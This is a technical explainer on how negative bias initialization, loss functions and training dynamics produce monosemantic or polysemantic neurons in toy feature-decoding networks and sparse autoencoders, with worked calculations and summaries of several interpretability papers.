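With negative starting biases, these networks still had roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature across a range of learning rates. A network can therefore develop single-feature neurons even when it isn't trained to output the features separately. Recovering the features is presumably a useful intermediate step, because a network that has recovered f can calculate Qf exactly.

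Jermyn and colleagues found the method less reliable on the absolute-value task. Several networks became largely polysemantic even though their biases started at −1, and these networks had higher losses than the more monosemantic ones. Slower bias decay and higher learning rates both helped.

They suggest that the absolute-value task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful range before the neurons have specialised. They found the same problem with rare features.

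The data may also be harder to decode, because the input is a compressed difference between two lists of features. If each list has the default frequency of 1/64, an entry of the difference is nonzero about 1/32 of the time. Each example then has about 16 active entries instead of 8, and they can be negative. For signed entries, the linear-programming threshold from Wu and Verdú is only about 13 active entries in 64 dimensions. The absolute-value task may therefore be beyond the point at which the decoders started to lose monosemantic neurons.

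### A fragile schedule

Jermyn and colleagues describe the method as somewhat fragile, because the biases must decay slowly compared with how fast the network learns. That speed depends on the task and on the feature frequencies, so a decay rate that works in one experiment can fail in another. A researcher could always choose a very slow rate, but then the loss takes a long time to level off. In a real network, some features are far rarer than others, so a single rate might be too fast for some and needlessly slow for the rest.

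They propose three remedies:

- choosing a separate decay rate for each neuron
- linking the decay to how quickly the other weights are changing, so that the biases wait while the network is still learning
- replacing the negative start with a penalty that pulls the biases towards a negative value throughout training

In preliminary tests, a permanent penalty produced more monosemantic networks than starting with biases near zero, but the right strength for the penalty was unclear. The penalty would also make the outcome depend less on the path that training takes. However, it changes the loss, so the final network may no longer be a minimum of the original loss.

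Before settling on plain decay, the researchers had tried ideas similar to the first two. They adjusted the biases according to how often each neuron fired, and according to the gradients of the biases. These variations were all more complicated than plain decay and did no better. In 2025, Chen and colleagues did make a per-neuron scheme work for sparse autoencoders, by adjusting each bias during training to keep the neuron's activity sparse without letting it stop firing entirely.

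A reader suggested shortening the silent period at the start by measuring the largest weighted sum in the untrained network and setting the biases just below its negative. This would save time without slowing the decay once neurons begin to fire. The main problem would remain, because the biases could still reach zero before the network had learned its rarer features.

### Why the method may not carry over to language models

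All these experiments use squared-error loss, but language models train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next word. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue that cross-entropy can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. They had tried to train monosemantic language models by forcing the neurons to fire sparsely, in the extreme case allowing only one to be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features.

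Their explanation uses a network with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each example contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines a different next word. The network can predict one set of probabilities when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't.

If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to give the other three words a probability of ⅓ each. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the network can always narrow the answer to two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

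With squared error, the two solutions have the same average loss. The monosemantic neuron makes no error on A. On each of the other features, its squared error is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔, so its average is ½. The polysemantic neuron always gives two words a probability of ½ each, so its squared error is always ¼ + ¼ = ½.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's design can't make it fully monosemantic, and they turned to sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error. They don't report testing negative starting biases on language models. In the feature decoder, those biases only had to steer training towards one of several solutions with nearly the same loss. When the polysemantic solution has a clearly lower loss, as in the four-feature example, a monosemantic start would help only if something kept training from reaching that solution.

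## What the neurons in a mostly monosemantic network compute

Feature decoders that start training with negative biases are simple enough to reverse-engineer. Jermyn and colleagues split the neurons in such a network by the sign of their bias, which roughly separates the monosemantic neurons (negative) from the polysemantic ones (positive). They then raised one feature's strength from 0 to 1, with every other feature off, and plotted how much each group added to that feature's output.

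The monosemantic neurons contribute nothing when the feature is weak and then a steeply rising line as it gets stronger, while the polysemantic neurons contribute a gently sloping straight line. The total stays below the true value, even though nothing interferes with the feature in this test, because several features are usually active at once in the training examples.

### The best answer under squared error

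When the true value is uncertain, the answer with the lowest average squared error is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a reading of 0.6 comes from a real feature half the time and from interference the other half, so the true value is either 0.6 or 0. Answering 0.6 or 0 gives an average squared error of 0.18, while answering 0.3 gives 0.09.

A neuron can read feature j by taking the dot product of the input x with p_j, the column of P that belongs to the feature. If p_j has length 1, the result is

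a = p_j · x = f_j + Σ_{l≠j} (p_j · p_l) f_l.

We can call a the apparent strength of the feature. The first term is its true strength and the sum is interference.

A rough calculation gives the size of the interference if all columns of P have length 1. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√64, and an active feature has an average squared value of ⅓. With 8 active features, the interference has a variance of about 8 × ⅓ × 1/64 = 0.042, so its standard deviation is about 0.2. With 2 active features, the standard deviation is about 0.1. This agrees with the rule in *The Ball and the Box* (2026) that interference grows in proportion to √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d is the number of dimensions.

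If all columns shared a different length, the feature and the interference would be rescaled equally, so their ratio would stay the same. Even the best weights for reading a feature would lower the standard deviation only from about 0.20 to 0.19.

If we treat the interference as bell-shaped, we can calculate how likely a feature is to be present at each apparent strength. At the default frequency of 1/64, the probability is about 5% at an apparent strength of 0.4, 41% at 0.6, and 95% at 0.8. The best output is therefore close to zero up to about 0.4, rises steeply, and then levels off somewhat below the apparent strength.

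### One bend or two

A ReLU neuron's output bends once, at the point where the neuron starts to fire. When a feature in the trained network has one monosemantic neuron, that neuron contributes nothing to the feature's output below a feature strength of about 0.4, which removes most of the interference. Above that, its contribution rises quickly towards the true value but stays below it.

One straight line can't follow both the steep part of the ideal curve and the flatter part above it. Some features therefore have two monosemantic neurons, which bend the output at about 0.4 and 0.8. The output rises steeply between the bends, and above 0.8 it follows the true value with a small downward correction.

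To reduce the slope at the second bend, the second neuron must have a negative outgoing weight. It responds only to its feature, but its effect is to lower that feature's output. Here is an example with invented weights, in which both neurons read the apparent strength a directly:

- one neuron: 1.6 · ReLU(a − 0.45)
- two neurons: 2 · ReLU(a − 0.45) − 1.3 · ReLU(a − 0.8)

The first bend is at 0.45 because that fits the rough estimate slightly better than 0.4.

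| Apparent strength | Chance that the feature is present | Best output | One neuron | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 41% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 77% | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 99.9% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The single neuron's output is much too low at apparent strengths of 0.7 and 0.8, and the second neuron corrects this. But apparent strengths in that range are rare, so by the same rough calculation, adding a second neuron for every feature would lower the loss by only a few per cent. This may be why the loss hardly improves once a layer has one neuron per feature.

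Jermyn and colleagues attribute the shortfall at high strengths to the chance that the feature is absent. In the rough calculation, that chance is tiny near a strength of 1, and most of the shortfall there arises because no feature can be stronger than 1. An apparent strength of 1 therefore usually comes from a somewhat weaker feature plus positive interference.

A network can also undershoot because doing so reduces errors in its other outputs. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), outputs rise only about 0.81 times as fast as they should. Features share neurons in that network, so an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, and lowering every response reduces the leakage.

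### The same shapes in signal processing

Engineers use similar curves to remove noise from signals. They rewrite the signal as a list of numbers, most of which contain only noise, and then set the small ones to zero. Soft thresholding with a cutoff of 0.4 turns every value between −0.4 and 0.4 into 0 and moves the rest 0.4 closer to zero. For positive values, a neuron with a bias of −0.4 and an outgoing weight of 1 does the same. The disadvantage is that large values, which almost certainly contain real signal, also lose 0.4.

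*WaveShrink with Firm Shrinkage* (Gao and Bruce, 1997) introduced a curve with two cutoffs to improve on this. According to *Thresholding functions*, in the manual for the signal-processing library PyWavelets, the method sets values below the lower cutoff to zero, leaves values above the upper one unchanged, and joins the two parts with a straight line. With cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.8, that line is 2(a − 0.4). The two-neuron features have nearly the same curve, but their output stays slightly below the true value at the top.

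Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe a theoretical construction that uses two ReLUs to clean up a noisy value in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Their features are either 0 or 1, so the network can push every value towards one of those two values. They insert these error-correcting steps between layers to keep interference from building up in a deep network. In the feature decoder, by contrast, feature strengths vary continuously, so the output has to keep rising after the second bend.

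Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed the internal activations of six models and measured the effect on later layers. Small changes had little effect. Larger changes had more effect along directions that probably represent features, such as gender or sentiment, than along mixtures of two such directions. We would expect this if the models suppress interference but let features through, though the true features are unknown.

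### Rarer features

Jermyn and colleagues repeated the analysis on a network trained with a feature frequency of 1/256, which gives 2 active features per example instead of 8:

| | ε = 1/64 | ε = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features | 8 | 2 |
| Estimated standard deviation of interference | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| First bend | about 0.4 | about 0.3 |
| Second bend, for features with two neurons | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |

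The second network's outputs for strong features are also closer to the true values. The two networks had different bias decay rates, but both trained without decay in the second half of training, so the difference probably matters little.

The bends move down as features become rarer. A rarer feature is less likely to be present, so it takes a higher apparent strength to make its presence likely. But fewer active features also cause less interference, which makes a given apparent strength stronger evidence that the feature is present, and this effect is larger. In the rough calculation, a feature is as likely to be present as absent at an apparent strength of 0.62 when ε = 1/64. If the features became four times rarer but the interference stayed the same, this point would rise to about 0.71. Halving the interference as well would lower it to about 0.37.

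For the rarer features, the rough calculation gives a best output of 0.02 at an apparent strength of 0.3, 0.30 at 0.4 and 0.50 at 0.5. This predicts the first bend well but puts the second nearer 0.5 than 0.6. The error probably comes from modeling the interference as a bell curve. Examples average only 2 active features but occasionally have 5 or 6, so large interference is more common than a bell curve implies.

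All of these estimates assume that features occur independently, so that interference carries no information about whether a feature is present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often occur together had directions that helped reconstruct each other. For example, "December" raised the output for "Christmas". Removing all of this interference would throw away useful information, so the best curve for correlated features could look different. The networks still needed a ReLU and negative biases to suppress the harmful interference.

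### The remaining polysemantic neurons

The polysemantic neurons respond to most features, and for most features their combined effect is almost linear in the feature's strength. It starts within 0.005 of zero and rises with a slope of 0.09 to 0.16, which typically changes by less than 0.01 as the strength goes from 0 to 1.

A straight line suggests that the positive-bias neurons stay above their thresholds, where ReLU passes its input through unchanged. If so, the whole group acts as a single matrix, which Jermyn and colleagues calculated by multiplying the projection P, the weights into these neurons and the weights out of them. Each entry in this 512-by-512 matrix shows how much one feature adds to one output.

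A matrix that copied the features perfectly would be the identity, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The network can't do this because the 512 features have to pass through 64 numbers. We can compare a matrix with the identity using its singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The identity has 512 singular values of 1. The polysemantic neurons' matrix has singular values that are all either 0 or between 0.99 and 1.03, and at most 64 of them can be nonzero. Jermyn and colleagues therefore describe it as a low-rank version of the identity, where the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

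The slopes fit this description. If the matrix copies 64 perpendicular directions exactly and erases the other 448, it is an orthogonal projection of rank 64. Prieto and colleagues note that the diagonal entries of such a matrix add up to its rank. Here the diagonal entries are the 512 slopes, so they should add up to 64 and average 0.125, which is near the middle of the observed range.

According to Shi and colleagues, this projection is also the best a purely linear decoder can do when features are uncorrelated and equally variable. A simple calculation shows why the slope is so low. Suppose a linear decoder outputs c times the apparent strength of a feature. It misses a fraction 1 − c of the true value and adds c times the interference, which has about 7 times the variance of the feature itself, even with the best weights. The error is then proportional to

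(1 − c)² + 7c²,

which is lowest at c = 1/8. A slope of 1 would reproduce the feature fully, but the error would be seven times that of always outputting zero.

### Why the network keeps a linear part

Jermyn and colleagues think the polysemantic neurons give each output a slight upward slope because the best output is never exactly zero. Even a weak signal could come from a real feature, and the monosemantic neurons don't respond to it.

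This explains the direction of the tilt but not its size. At an apparent strength of 0.2, the best output in the rough calculation is about 0.003, while a slope of 0.125 adds 0.025.

The larger tilt makes sense if we consider all the outputs together. The input is exactly Pf, so the correct list of features always reproduces the input when P compresses it again. If the network's output y doesn't have this property, the following correction restores it:

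y + P⁺(x − Py).

Here P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, maps an input to the list of feature values with the smallest norm that P would compress to that input. The correction never increases the squared error, because it removes the part of the error in the 64 directions visible in the input and leaves the rest unchanged.

The term P⁺x is linear in the input. It equals P⁺Pf, and P⁺P is an orthogonal projection with 64 singular values of 1, like the matrix the polysemantic neurons form. The other term, −P⁺Py, needs no extra neurons, because training can build it into the monosemantic neurons' outgoing weights.

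If this explanation is right, each monosemantic neuron should also have small outgoing weights to the outputs of other features. When the neuron's own feature is active, these weights would cancel most of the tilt it causes in those outputs. Jermyn and colleagues don't report whether the weights follow this pattern, but it would be easy to check with their published code.

### Why there are 65 of them

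In the networks that started with negative biases and had 64 input dimensions, exactly 65 neurons ended up with positive biases, whatever the learning rate. Jermyn and colleagues then changed the number of input dimensions and counted neurons with a bias above 0.05:

| Input dimensions d | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|
| 32 | 33 |
| 64 | 65 |
| 128 | 130 |

The number of linear neurons stays close to d because the input contains only d numbers. Once a group of linear neurons passes on all of them, the output of any additional linear neuron is just a combination of the others' outputs. The count doesn't depend on the number of features, or on the total number of neurons as long as there are enough.

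The positive biases keep these neurons linear by shifting their weighted sums upwards, so that the sums rarely fall below zero.

However, the biases also add a constant to each neuron's output, and the network has no biases on its final outputs to subtract it. During training, the outgoing weights adjust so that these constants cancel, and together the biases change each output by less than 0.005.

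Jermyn and colleagues don't know why the count is always slightly higher than d. The need to cancel the biases accounts for at least one extra neuron. Take a single input z between −1 and 1. One neuron with a bias of 1 outputs z + 1, and nothing can remove the 1. A second neuron can output −z + 1, and half the difference between the two is

½[(z + 1) − (−z + 1)] = z.

One dimension therefore requires two neurons, and by the same reasoning, d dimensions require at least d + 1. With only d neurons, any outgoing weights that kept all d numbers distinct would also pass on the biases.

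This only partly explains the excess over d. It matches the counts of 33 and 65, but 130 is one more than the minimum. It also doesn't explain why training ends up so close to the minimum, when a network with 1,024 neurons could spread the same linear map over many more of them.

### Two parts of one algorithm

Sorting the neurons by score or bias separates two parts of the network that do different jobs. Each monosemantic neuron detects whether the reading for its feature is strong enough to indicate that the feature is present, and estimates its strength. The polysemantic neurons pass on a faint linear copy of the whole input. The network's outputs add the two together.

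The polysemantic neurons have some of the lowest scores in the network, but as a group they compute its simplest function. They can only be understood as a group because neurons that stay in the linear range of their ReLU have no special axes, just like neurons in a linear layer. Even good labels for these individual neurons would therefore reveal little.

The same explanation can't account for the highly polysemantic networks that form at low learning rates. These networks have far fewer monosemantic neurons but match the loss of the mostly monosemantic networks, whereas a purely linear decoder would have a loss of about 2.3. The polysemantic neurons must therefore also do much of the denoising.

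## A proof that negative biases can produce single-feature neurons

Jermyn and colleagues got mostly monosemantic networks by starting the biases at negative values, but their experiments don't show why this works. Chen and colleagues partly explained it in 2025. They proved that training a simplified sparse autoencoder with a fixed negative bias produces, for every feature, at least one neuron whose weights point almost exactly in that feature's direction.

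### The simplified autoencoder

Each example is a mixture of feature directions,

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_N v_N.

This is the same as x = Pf in the feature decoder, with the directions v_j as the columns of P. The strengths f_j are never negative, at most s of them are nonzero, and their squares add up to 1. In the simplest case, exactly s features are active, each at strength 1/√s. The d entries of each direction are random draws from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so each direction has length about √d.

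Any two features must also rarely occur together. Among the examples that contain one feature, the fraction that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√N. Without a condition like this, there may be no single correct set of features, because two features that always appear together could just as well be counted as one. Chen and colleagues prove separately that, under their conditions, any other set of features that explains the same data either matches the original set or splits some of its features into finer ones.

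The network has k neurons and tries to reproduce x:

y = a · Σᵢ wᵢ φ(wᵢ · x + b).

Neuron i uses the vector wᵢ as both its incoming and outgoing weights, and φ is a smoothed ReLU. Training changes only the weights, and each step ends by rescaling every wᵢ to length 1. The bias b is the same fixed negative number for every neuron.

The fixed bias and the unit length determine how often a neuron fires. The dot product of a unit-length w with a random feature direction follows a standard Gaussian, and w · x does too because the squared strengths add up to 1. The neuron fires when w · x is greater than −b, so its firing frequency p is the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds −b. At b = −2, p is about 0.023. The proof shows that this relationship between p and b stays approximately true for the few steps that training takes.

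The output scale a is close to zero, which makes the neurons learn independently of one another. Neurons in an autoencoder normally interact because each one's gradient depends on the error x − y, and y includes the output of every neuron. When a is tiny, the error is practically x, so the other neurons have almost no effect on each neuron's gradient. Chen and colleagues divide the gradient by a so that the weights still move.

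### How a neuron settles on one feature

With an ordinary ReLU, one training step changes a neuron's weights from w to

(w + ηg)/‖w + ηg‖, where g = Σ (2w · x + b) x.

Here η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the examples that make the neuron fire. Each of these examples moves the weights towards itself, and the more strongly it activates the neuron, the further it moves them. The other examples have no effect.

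With 128 features in 64 dimensions, three active at a time, and a bias of b = −2, each feature is present in 3/128, or 2.3%, of examples. At initialization, a neuron's dot product with a given feature direction is typically about 1 in size, but it exceeds 3.46 for about one neuron in 3,800. At 3.46, the feature adds 3.46/√3 ≈ 2 to the neuron's weighted sum, just enough to offset the bias. The neuron then fires on half of the examples that contain the feature and on about 2.3% of the rest, so about a third of the examples that make it fire contain the feature. With a bias of zero, the share would be less than 5%.

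The examples that contain the feature all pull the weights towards it. The other examples contain many different mixtures of features, so their pulls largely cancel except along the weights' current direction. In a rough calculation with a high learning rate, the cosine between the weights and the feature rises from 0.43 to about 0.8 after one step and to above 0.95 after two. By then the feature adds more than 4 to the sum, so the neuron fires almost every time the feature is present.

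Ignoring constants, the pull along the neuron's current direction is proportional to p, and the pull towards the feature is proportional to εd times the cosine between that direction and the feature. If p is much smaller than εd, the second pull soon becomes the stronger one. This is why the number of steps in the theorem doesn't grow with the number of features. However, the steps must be large, with a learning rate of at least roughly 1 divided by the number of examples that make the neuron fire.

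### Conditions on bias, width and balance

The theorem shows that, with high probability, every feature has its own neuron, and that the cosine between each feature and its neuron approaches 1 as N grows. It requires a suitable bias, enough neurons and reasonably balanced features.

In terms of firing frequency, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bias condition is

1/N ≪ p ≪ min(N^(−(1 + c²)/2), d/N).

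The number c, which Chen and colleagues call the concentration coefficient, depends on how much the strengths vary. It equals 1/√s if all active features are equally strong and is larger otherwise.

For N = 128 and c = 1/√3, the lower limit is 1/128, or about 0.008. The first upper limit is 128^(−2/3), or about 0.04, and the second, d/N, is stricter only with five dimensions or fewer. A standard Gaussian exceeds 2.4 with probability 0.008 and 1.8 with probability 0.04, so the bias should be between about −2.4 and −1.8. A bias of −2 is in this range and makes each neuron fire about as often as each feature occurs.

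These numbers are only a guide, because the theorem is about very large N. The proof treats p and e^(−b²/2) as interchangeable, but at b = −2 they are 0.023 and 0.135. The theorem's original inequality restricts b²/(2 ln N) to between ⅔ and 1, which at N = 128 puts b between −3.1 and −2.5 instead. The inequality also has an unspecified error of order (ln ln N)/ln N. At N = 128, (ln ln N)/ln N is 0.33, about as large as the gap between ⅔ and 1.

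The width condition ensures that some neuron starts close enough to each feature. If all active features are equally strong, the network needs roughly

k ≥ N/p^s

neurons. A lower firing frequency means a higher threshold, so a neuron needs a bigger head start. More active features make each one weaker, which has the same effect. In the example with b = −2, the formula gives about 11 million neurons for 128 features.

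Features that are sometimes strong need far fewer. If a feature reaches strength ½ in a fair share of its examples, the exponent for that feature is 1/(½)² = 4, even if seven features are active at once.

The balance condition rules out features that are much rarer than the most common one or almost always very weak.

The theorem also requires at least three active features per example when they are all equally strong, which oddly excludes some data that looks easier. This is because no other feature may make the neuron fire by itself at the start. The proof allows for another feature with a dot product of up to 2√(ln N), which adds 2√(ln N)/√s to the sum. The bias can't be more negative than −√(2 ln N), so it is only sure to stop the neuron from firing if s is greater than 2. The restriction seems to come from the method of proof, since nothing suggests that examples with one or two features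 are harder to learn from.

### Why neurons pick up features near their own frequency

With s features active at a time, each feature has a frequency of ε = s/N. For a large but fixed s, the bias condition becomes approximately

ε ≲ p ≲ min(√ε, dε).

Chen and colleagues call this "neuron resonance", by analogy with tuning a radio. A neuron has to be in the right range for a feature's frequency, but it doesn't have to match it exactly.

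If p is far below ε, the neuron misses most of the examples that contain its feature, and it needs a much larger head start to fire on the rest. If p is too high, examples without the feature dominate the updates. They overwhelm the pull towards the feature when p approaches dε. Their updates also stop cancelling properly, because a neuron that fires on one example with some other feature tends to fire on others with that feature, and these all pull it in a common direction. This second effect causes the √ε limit.

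When many features share few dimensions, dε is the stricter limit, and the acceptable range is narrow but widens as dimensions are added. Above about √N dimensions, √ε becomes the stricter limit, and adding dimensions no longer raises the limit.

### Simulations

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data with a more realistic autoencoder. It used an ordinary ReLU and an output scale of 1, so the neurons did affect one another. The biases started at zero, and the method adjusted them during training to move each neuron toward a target firing frequency. It lowered a neuron's bias slightly if the neuron fired too often and raised the bias if the neuron had almost stopped firing.

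They measured success by the feature recovery rate, the fraction of features whose cosine similarity with at least one neuron's weights is above a cutoff. With 128 features, three active at a time, and 512 neurons, recovery was high over a wide band of firing frequencies above ε. The band included some settings that the theorem doesn't cover, which is consistent with the theorem because its conditions are sufficient for recovery but may not be necessary. With 65,536 features and about 262,000 neurons, the successful region was much narrower when there were few dimensions, and its upper edge rose in proportion to d, as predicted.

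In tests with 384 features in 100 dimensions, the number of neurons needed also grew exponentially with the number of active features. In tests of imbalance, half of the features were rarer than the others. When all neurons had the same target frequency, the recovery rate dropped markedly once the rare features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With four groups of neurons, each with its own target frequency, the network still recovered many of the rare features when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often. Separate targets gave no clear advantage when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

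Another test compared this method with TopK, which keeps only the K most active neurons for each example. Half the examples had 3 active features and the other half had 20, out of 128 features in 42 dimensions. All features had a frequency of about 0.09. The table gives the feature recovery rate at two cutoffs:

| Method | Cosine of at least 0.8 | Cosine of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 20 | 100% | 98% |
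| TopK, K = 30 | 98% | 24% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 95% | 23% |
| Grouped targets from 0.001 to 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Grouped targets, badly chosen | 38% | 4% |

The last row is the most relevant to the theorem. The data were the same and only the target frequencies were unsuitable, yet the network recovered hardly any features accurately. So a negative bias isn't enough, because its size has to suit the features.

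### How far the theorem reaches

The simulations support the theorem's predictions about frequency, but they succeed with far fewer neurons than it requires. For 128 features with three active, the formula N/p^s gives between 2 million and 270 million neurons across the allowed range of p, while the experiment used 512.

Part of the gap comes from loose bounds. A direct calculation for b = −2 shows that about 30,000 random neurons would very probably give each of the 128 features a neuron with the head start described above. That is still about 60 times as many as in the experiment. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to competition, which the tiny output scale removes from the theory. In a normal network, once one neuron has learned a feature, the output y contains that feature, so the error x − y no longer does. Other neurons are then pushed only weakly towards it and can learn something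 else. Independent neurons can't divide up the features like this, so the theorem needs enough of them for every feature to get a neuron with a head start by chance. How to include competition in the proof remains an open question.

The assumption of random Gaussian directions is probably a bigger limitation than the smoothed ReLU, because features in real models may be arranged in more structured ways. The proof needs a function without a sharp corner, but that function can be very close to ReLU, and the simulations worked with ReLU itself.

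The theorem also covers only one neuron per feature. If a network has millions of neurons for 128 features, nearly all the neurons could be polysemantic without contradicting the theorem. A recovery rate of 100% has the same weakness, since it doesn't depend on what the remaining neurons do.

Even a perfectly aligned neuron may fall short of the 0.999 cutoff for the monosemanticity score. With 128 features in 100 dimensions and b = −2, such a neuron outputs about 8 for its own feature. But two or three of the other features would typically activate it slightly on single-feature inputs, lowering its score to roughly 0.9. Features in the training examples have a strength of only 1/√3, and at that strength another feature by itself would rarely activate the neuron.

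Chen and colleagues' result is compatible with *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features fully unless these are extremely sparse. Full recovery in that paper means that the neurons' outputs reproduce the features' values, whereas Chen and colleagues require only that the weights point in the right directions. A neuron can have the right direction and still output the wrong value, as the monosemantic neurons in the feature decoder do when their outputs are too low. Extremely sparse features are an exception because nearly every example then has at most one active feature, and so no interference to correct for.

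### Comparison with the 2022 experiments

The theorem supports the most likely explanation for the results of Jermyn and colleagues, which is that a strong negative bias gives an early advantage to the features a neuron already responds to most strongly. Chen and colleagues prove that this advantage can grow into nearly perfect alignment. Their tests with unequal feature frequencies also fit the finding that a single rate of bias decay doesn't suit common and rare features equally well.

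The theorem's numbers match the feature decoder's only loosely. If we treat the decoder's data as having eight equally strong active features out of 512, the theorem allows firing frequencies from about 0.002 to 0.03, a range that includes the features' own frequency of 1/64. The corresponding biases are about −1.9 to −2.9 times the typical size of a neuron's weighted sum, or roughly −0.4 to −0.6 in the decoder. A bias that starts at −1 and decays towards zero passes through this range. But the decoders still formed many monosemantic neurons with starting biases not much more negative than −0.125, so the theorem doesn't explain where their threshold lies. It would also require hundreds of trillions of neurons, while the decoders had 1,024.

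The proof doesn't cover several of the 2022 findings. The decoder has separate outgoing weights and its biases are free to change, so a proof about fixed biases can't show that the monosemantic solution survives after the decay stops. It also doesn't explain why that solution has about the same loss as the polysemantic one. Every neuron in the theorem has the same negative bias, so the network can't form the 65 or so positive-bias neurons that carried the linear part of the decoder's output.

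## Features that land on the same neuron by chance

In Chen and colleagues' proof, a feature gets its own neuron because some neuron's random starting weights happen to favour it. One neuron's starting weights can also favour two features by chance. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with several times as many neurons as features.

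Their network copies its input through a layer of k neurons:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh).

It resembles the copying network of Elhage and colleagues, but has no biases and applies ReLU only to the outputs, so its neurons can output negative numbers. Every training example is a single-feature input, so there are only N different examples and no two features are ever active together. Row i of W, written wᵢ, lists the k weights that connect feature i to the neurons. The same weights connect the neurons to feature i's output. Lecomte and colleagues argue that this sharing makes little difference, because separate incoming and outgoing weights would become nearly identical during training.

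The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' outputs. When only feature i is active, the neurons output exactly wᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ). Over all N examples, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in wᵢ.

The squared error is zero if every wᵢ has length 1 and no two of them are less than 90° apart. Giving each feature its own neuron achieves this, but two features can also share a neuron if the first has weight 1 and the second has weight −1. When the first feature is on, the neuron outputs 1, so the first output is 1 and the second is ReLU(−1) = 0. When the second is on, the neuron outputs −1, so the first output is ReLU(−1) = 0 and the second is (−1)(−1) = 1. The L1 penalty is the same in both arrangements, so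 the total loss is too.

### How one neuron takes over a feature

Leaving out a constant factor, gradient descent changes wᵢ at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

The first term pushes wᵢ towards length 1. The second pushes it away from the weights of any feature less than 90° from it, and the third pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength.

Suppose for now that features don't overlap, so the second term is zero. A weight of size |w| then changes at the rate (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ. It grows if it is above the threshold

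θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

and shrinks if it is below. The upward push is proportional to the weight's size, while the downward push is the same for all weights, so large weights grow at the expense of small ones.

For example, if a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to three neurons and λ is 0.012, its squared length is 0.98 and the threshold is 0.012/(1 − 0.98) = 0.6. The largest weight grows at a rate of 0.004, while the other two shrink at rates of 0.002 and 0.006.

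The threshold rises as weights disappear. The length of wᵢ soon settles where the push towards 1 balances the penalty, which makes the threshold approximately

θ ≈ ‖wᵢ‖²/‖wᵢ‖₁.

This is an average of the weights' sizes, with larger weights counting for more. Unless all the remaining weights are equal, the smallest is below this average, so weights keep dropping out until one is left. In the example, the last weight settles at about 0.994, slightly below 1 because of the penalty. Two equal weights could balance, but any small difference between them would grow.

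The order of the weights never changes, so the feature ends up on the neuron where its starting weight was largest. Lecomte and colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic. The starting weights are random, with an average of zero and a typical size of 1/√k. The penalty must not be much larger than 1/√k, or it would immediately push all the weights to zero.

They also estimated how long the process takes. After an initial period of about 1/(λ√k), the number of neurons still connected to the feature falls with training time t as 1/(λt)², reaching 1 at around t = 1/λ. This finishing time doesn't depend on k, so a wider layer takes no longer. In *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding*, the code that accompanies the analysis, a single feature starts connected to 100,000 neurons with λ = 0.00001. The formula then predicts little change before t = 300, about 100 neurons left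 at t = 10,000, and one at about t = 100,000.

### Same signs and opposite signs

Interference between features is weak at first if there are at least as many neurons as features. Two random lists of k weights have a dot product of only about 1/√k, and positive dot products shrink quickly during training. Interference matters later, when two features have each lost most of their weights and still share a neuron. The outcome then depends on the signs of their weights.

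Suppose the two weights, a and b, are both positive. Each feature then produces a false reading of ab in the other's output. Interference reduces a at the rate ab² and b at the rate a²b, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, a shrinks at a rate of 0.096 and b at 0.144. Interference on its own keeps a² − b² constant, so when b reaches zero, a is still √0.2, or about 0.45, and can grow back. The feature whose weight vanished has to be represented by another neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call this a malign collision and note that it can sometimes eliminate both weights.

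If the weights have opposite signs, the false reading is negative and the output ReLU turns it into zero. This benign collision adds nothing to the loss, so nothing pushes the features apart. Both stay on the neuron, which makes it polysemantic.

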